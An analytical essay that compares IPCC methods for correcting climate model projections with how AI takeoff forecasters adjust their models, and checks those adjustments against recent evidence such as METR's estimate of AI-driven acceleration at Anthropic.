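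In *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of that report, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) called this range only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. One reason was that nobody had designed the set of models to cover the full uncertainty. Another was that the models' 90% range for the transient climate response, a standard measure of how much the planet warms while carbon dioxide is rising, matched the range that the IPCC considered only likely after weighing several kinds of evidence.

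The central 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and the central 66% extends 0.95. Lowering the probability of the same range from 90% to 66% therefore raises the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.72, from 0.7 to 1.2 °C.

| Warming | Models taken at face value | Range treated as 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.8% | 8% |
| Above 4 °C | 33% | 40% |
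| Above 5 °C | 3% | 14% |
| Above 6 °C | 0.05% | 2.8% |

The chance of warming above 4 °C rises by a fifth, but the chance of warming above 6 °C rises more than fiftyfold. The new 90% range runs from 1.7 to 5.7 °C. These figures take "at least 66%" to mean exactly 66%, which gives the widest range. If it meant 80%, the chance of warming above 6 °C would be about 0.5%. Collins and colleagues stress that their ranges are expert assessments and not probability distributions, so the IPCC gives no figures for these tails.

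A range can also narrow because it leaves out a source of uncertainty. The previous IPCC report had put likely warming between 40% below and 60% above the models' average, which would be 2.2 to 5.9 °C here. That range allowed for uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans would absorb as the planet warmed. The later simulations excluded this uncertainty by taking the concentration of carbon dioxide as given, and Collins and colleagues warn against comparing the two ranges. The same caution applies to comparing AI Futures Project forecasts from before and after August 2026, when the project stopped allowing for deliberate slowdowns.

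Takeoff forecasters have also widened their distributions. Kokotajlo did so in December 2025, using judgement rather than a rule based on outside evidence. The next table applies the IPCC's factor to Davidson's 2023 simulation of the time from 20% to full automation, multiplying each takeoff's logarithmic distance from the median by 1.72.

| | Simulation | Widened | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
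| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 36 years | 20 years |
| Under a year | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| Over ten years | 14% | 27% | 20% |

The widened distribution is close to Davidson's forecast for short takeoffs, but the similarity doesn't confirm either one. Davidson added probability to short takeoffs because AI might improve in a sudden jump, while the factor of 1.72 reflects evidence about the climate. Widening also leaves the median unchanged, so it can allow for unknown errors in either direction but can't correct for a known friction, which shifts the forecast in one direction.

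### Giving less weight to models that run hot

Widening the range treats all models as equally credible, which became hard to defend with the next generation of climate models. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight, for *The "hot model" problem*, that about 20% of them warmed by 5 °C or more when carbon dioxide doubled, compared with the IPCC's central estimate of 3 °C. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) lists the treatment of airborne particles and stronger warming feedbacks from clouds as proposed explanations for the higher warming.

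*Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) describes how the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report stopped treating climate models' temperature projections as equally plausible. The report produced its "assessed" warming by combining the projections with evidence about ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. On this evidence, the models that project the most warming probably project too much.

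Such evidence can lower the estimated chance of extreme warming much more than it lowers the average estimate. As a simplified example, suppose eight models warm by 3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and two warm by 5 °C, so their unweighted average is 3.4 °C. If the observed record is five times as likely under the cooler models, Bayes' rule cuts the combined weight of the two hotter models, and so the chance of 5 °C of warming, from 20% to about 5%. The average falls only to 3.1 °C.

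In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to follow the IPCC. But according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, the assessed projections created a problem for people who study local rainfall or daily extremes, because they need more detail than a global average. Researchers can get round this by studying the climate at a set level of warming, such as 2 °C, in whatever year each model reaches it. Takeoff forecasters can similarly study what follows a milestone such as Automated Coder without settling when it will arrive.

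Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) opposed the advice in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, a letter to *Nature*. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* also defends hot simulations as a way to explore very high warming. That is a good reason to keep running hot models, but not to give their results as much probability as those of other models. A planner designing sea walls may want to know what happens at 5 °C even if that much warming is unlikely, and a government preparing for AI has the same reason to study a two-month takeoff.

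The AI Futures Project used a method close to the IPCC's in November 2026, when it kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's evidence of faster progress. That evidence favoured the fast runs, whereas climate evidence counted against the hot models. The IPCC could check its models against several independent kinds of evidence, while the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an assessment of one company. Formal methods such as stacking would need an even longer record.

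### Running the same experiments

Both IPCC corrections depended on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups around the world run their models on agreed experiments. Some experiments use realistic scenarios for the century, and others are artificial, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Since every group starts from the same concentrations, most of the differences in projected warming come from how the models respond.

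Takeoff models are hard to compare in this way because they predict different things, but modellers could still agree on a few artificial experiments:

- Multiply research labour by 900 overnight, hold compute constant, and report the pace of software progress after one, four and twelve months.
- Repeat this with compute doubling every year.
- Halt all training runs for three months in the middle, and report how much of the lost progress developers later recover.

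Even the first experiment would be informative, because its result depends heavily on how easily labour can replace compute. Modellers who disagree about the length of takeoff could see whether their assumptions about this explain the disagreement. The third experiment would show which models imply that a pause only delays progress and which imply that developers catch up.

Agreement between the models would still be weak evidence that they were right. Almost all the climate models in the Fifth Assessment left out nitrate particles, which cool the planet and which Collins and colleagues expected to increase substantially. Averaging more models could not correct an omission nearly all of them shared. Takeoff models have fewer authors and mostly start from the same economic theory of innovation, so their omissions probably overlap even more.

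### Why the climate analogy is limited

Climate models rest on physical laws that hold at temperatures nobody has measured. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree it warms, and physicists can derive that figure without fitting it to past warming. Takeoff models have no comparable laws to rest on. Some published estimates of r, the returns to research, imply that progress would accelerate and others imply that it wouldn't, and r may change as AI takes over the research.

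Climate scientists also have a long record to test their models against. Thermometers show the world warmed by 0.61 ± 0.06 °C between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005, and evidence from ancient climates covers much larger changes. AI researchers have some data on algorithmic progress and a few years of data on AI assistance, all from before full automation.

Takeoff forecasting resembles the economic half of climate economics more than the physical half. Economists can't derive the damage from 3 °C of warming from physical laws, and the two estimates that Barrage and Nordhaus tested, 3.1% and 9%, differ by a factor of almost three. Flat allowances and separate modules come from this half, where the evidence is thin. The IPCC could widen ranges and reweight models because it had independent evidence about how the whole climate responds. That evidence doesn't justify applying the IPCC's factor of 1.72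 to takeoff forecasts.

DICE's damage estimates also show how much a model's omissions can matter, even after decades of work. Estimated damages at 3 °C rose by one percentage point between the 2016 and 2023 versions, the same amount that Barrage and Nordhaus added for tipping points. Climate economists had time to make that revision because the warming they study takes decades. Many of the AI takeoffs that forecasters consider plausible would begin and end within eight years, the time between the IPCC's Fifth and Sixth Assessments of the physical science.

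## How the corrections have fared so far

Davidson's 30% allowance for frictions and Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% are still untested, because no takeoff has finished. For now, forecasters can only check how fast AI is improving and whether early milestones arrive on time.

Comparing the dates of two milestones with a forecaster's median dates doesn't test a takeoff forecast properly. Lifland said in his AXRP interview that his median date for Automated Coder was about three years before his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. But his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails, so the difference between the median dates doesn't have to equal the median time between the milestones.

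### Scoring a correction

Scoring a correction means applying a proper scoring rule to the probabilities from before and after it, once the outcome is known. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. One example is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, where a score closer to zero is better.

Davidson's simulation gave a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, and he raised this to 24%. If takeoff lasts less than a year, his correction will have improved the log score from ln 0.15 = −1.90 to ln 0.24 = −1.43. If it lasts longer, the correction will have worsened the score slightly, from −0.16 to −0.27.

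Conditional forecasts are harder to score. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no government-imposed slowdown, so nobody will be able to score them if governments impose the pause that the group's forecasters have called for.

Judging a correction also requires a measurable outcome. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the longest coding tasks that AI would complete about half the time by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about eight months. Cotra's correction was in the right direction, but it added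 less than two months of progress at the old pace.

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained too few long tasks. Cotra's whole range fits inside that interval, so the measurement can't show which of her percentiles was closest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

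### Wrong inputs in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model, with his preferred settings, predicted AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that, with newer data, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The newer data moved the date roughly a decade earlier, while Davidson's allowance for frictions had lengthened the median takeoff by less than a year.

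The two changes affect different quantities, but they interact. Suppose, for example, that AGI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and frictions make the wait 30% longer. If effective compute actually grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 10.4 years with frictions included. A forecaster who assumes growth of only 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and ignores frictions predicts 17 years. Adding the correct 30% for frictions raises the prediction to 22 years, which makes the forecast worse.

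Kannegieter argued in a 2023 review that the dates should be later than those from Davidson's model, but newer data suggest they should be earlier. The revised date is still only a model's output. The revision shows that some of the inputs were wrong, but the model could still predict too fast a takeoff for other reasons.

### How the AI Futures Project's medians moved

Lifland's best-known correction, which moved the superhuman coder from the old model's December 2028 to 2030, still looked successful in December 2025.

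Since then the evidence has moved against him. The table gives the median dates for Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone.

| | Model, December 2025 | Own forecast, December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2030 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

In December both forecasters moved the model's date later, but the uncorrected date was closer to their own August forecasts. Lifland's corrected date was about two and a half years from his August forecast, while the model's was less than a year from it. Part of the change in their forecasts may come from the new condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which some of the December forecasts may not have assumed.

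New inputs again mattered a good deal. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. For a fixed number of doublings, those changes alone shorten the wait by 27% and 18%, respectively.

In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

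If the November forecast is right, a superhuman coder should also arrive by 2027, because automating all AI research includes automating the coding. The old model's uncorrected date of December 2028 would then be closer than Lifland's 2030, as it would be for any arrival before about autumn 2029. Whether his correction looks good or bad depends on which later forecast it is compared with, and the milestone has not yet been reached.

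A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it, so revisions should go in either direction about equally often. This group's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier in three consecutive updates. Three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so the run is only weak evidence that the forecasters were adjusting too slowly.

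### The pace of *AI 2027* as a correction factor

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their group's scenario against real events. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65%.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph. That graph contained an error, and the growth was 104% of the pace on a path the model could actually have produced.

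The estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the categories a better guide. Preliminary data in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Dropping SWE-bench, which had been one of the slowest measures, may have raised the estimate.

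One critic objected that the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, even though the group itself estimated that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Giving uplift a low weight matters a lot because uplift drives the feedback loop.

An outsider's grading gave a similar pace. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, reality was about one month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025. The scenario was six months old by then, so events had moved at about 83% of its pace.

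To use the pace as a correction factor, a forecaster stretches the scenario's calendar:

corrected date = April 2025 + months from April 2025 in the scenario / pace

In the scenario, takeoff runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence over 2027. The table shows the formula's results for the start and end of that year.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
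|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 | 13 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 | 18 months |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 | 20 months |

The big advantage of this correction over a list of frictions is that the measured pace, like a base rate, includes delays that nobody anticipated.

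The formula's weakness is that it assumes the measured pace will continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment the takeoff in their model's 65% case ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The formula also applies a pace measured before takeoff to the takeoff itself, when the frictions may be quite different. Kokotajlo himself expected a faster takeoff than the adjusted version gave, with a median at the time of about one year rather than two.

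By November one measure, the speed-up from AI, had moved five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up 19 months after publication, a level the scenario gave for month 24, so the pace was about 126%. A factor of 75% would have been badly wrong for this measure, which matters most to takeoff.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The 1.7 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

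METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR offers two explanations for why including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

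METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the idea that AI assistance isn't the only cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

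The cause matters because takeoff models depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. If AI causes 80% of a doubling in logarithmic terms, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The table shows the results for other values.

| Total acceleration | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to narrow this range. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

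Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute speeds up progress 1.24-fold without any additional help from AI. This would explain a little under a third of a doubling, which weakens METR's 80% figure but leaves AI as the largest cause. Any acceleration that came from more experiment compute would also be a poor guide to a takeoff in which the supply of chips stays fixed.

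Tadepalli also doubts staff reports of very large gains. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up of people's own work reached 12-fold in October. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He estimates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold in research work and about 1.1-fold in overall progress. Since GPT-5.2 was already useful, the answers don't capture AI's total contribution.

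Others think METR was too cautious. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models may plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold as far back as July.

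### What the acceleration implies for earlier discounts

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model implied that a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was very unlikely. If METR's central estimate is right, the model was too slow before anyone adjusted it, although forecasters tend to assume that idealized models are too fast. Halstead's reduction of the chance of Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60% and the time Lifland added for unknown errors then look like mistakes. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.2, the case against their adjustments is much weaker.

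Even then, the discounts would account for only part of the error. Suppose that in October 2025 someone expected progress to continue at its historical rate, minus 20% for frictions. They would have predicted 0.8 years' worth of progress over the next year, but METR measured 1.9. Without the discount they would have predicted one year's worth, so the discount caused less than a fifth of the error, and assuming that the old rate would continue caused the rest.

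METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz emphasizes. That is a reason to reduce discounts for frictions that should already be visible at twice the old pace, but it is weaker evidence about delays of fixed length. A company could double its pace without much trouble and still be slowed by such a delay later. In the earlier example of a twelve-month research cycle with one month of training, training takes up 15% of the cycle when other work goes twice as fast, but 48% when that work goes ten times as fast.

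The assessment also concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate and to score. It has little bearing on discounts for delays from customer adoption, construction or regulation, so people forecasting economic effects have less reason to change those discounts.

### How much a few cases can show

The corrections made so far are too few and too closely related to show whether correcting takeoff models generally helps. If a method improved forecasts 70% of the time, it would take nearly 40 independent cases to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland made their December corrections to the same model after discussing the same evidence, so those corrections count as little more than one case.

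The forecasters who wrote the *AI 2027* predictions also did most of the judging, including grading them and deciding which ones to drop and how to average the rest. They don't seem to have judged in their own favor, since they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 even though that made their scenario look worse. They also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results, so readers can calculate a different average.

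*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some evidence about which way forecasters err. It compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and Todd found his own forecasts too slow as well. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months, so multiplying their timelines by one to three would have worked well.

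Todd's comparison suggests that over these 18 months, adding time to a forecast needed more justification than removing it. It doesn't show that frictions are small, because most of these forecasters weren't correcting an idealized model and no takeoff was completed in that period.

Halstead's correction can be tested by January 2030, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. The model gives a 70% chance that Automated Coder will arrive by then, and Halstead gives 60%. Its arrival would favour the model's forecast by odds of only seven to six, while its failure to arrive would favour Halstead's by four to three.
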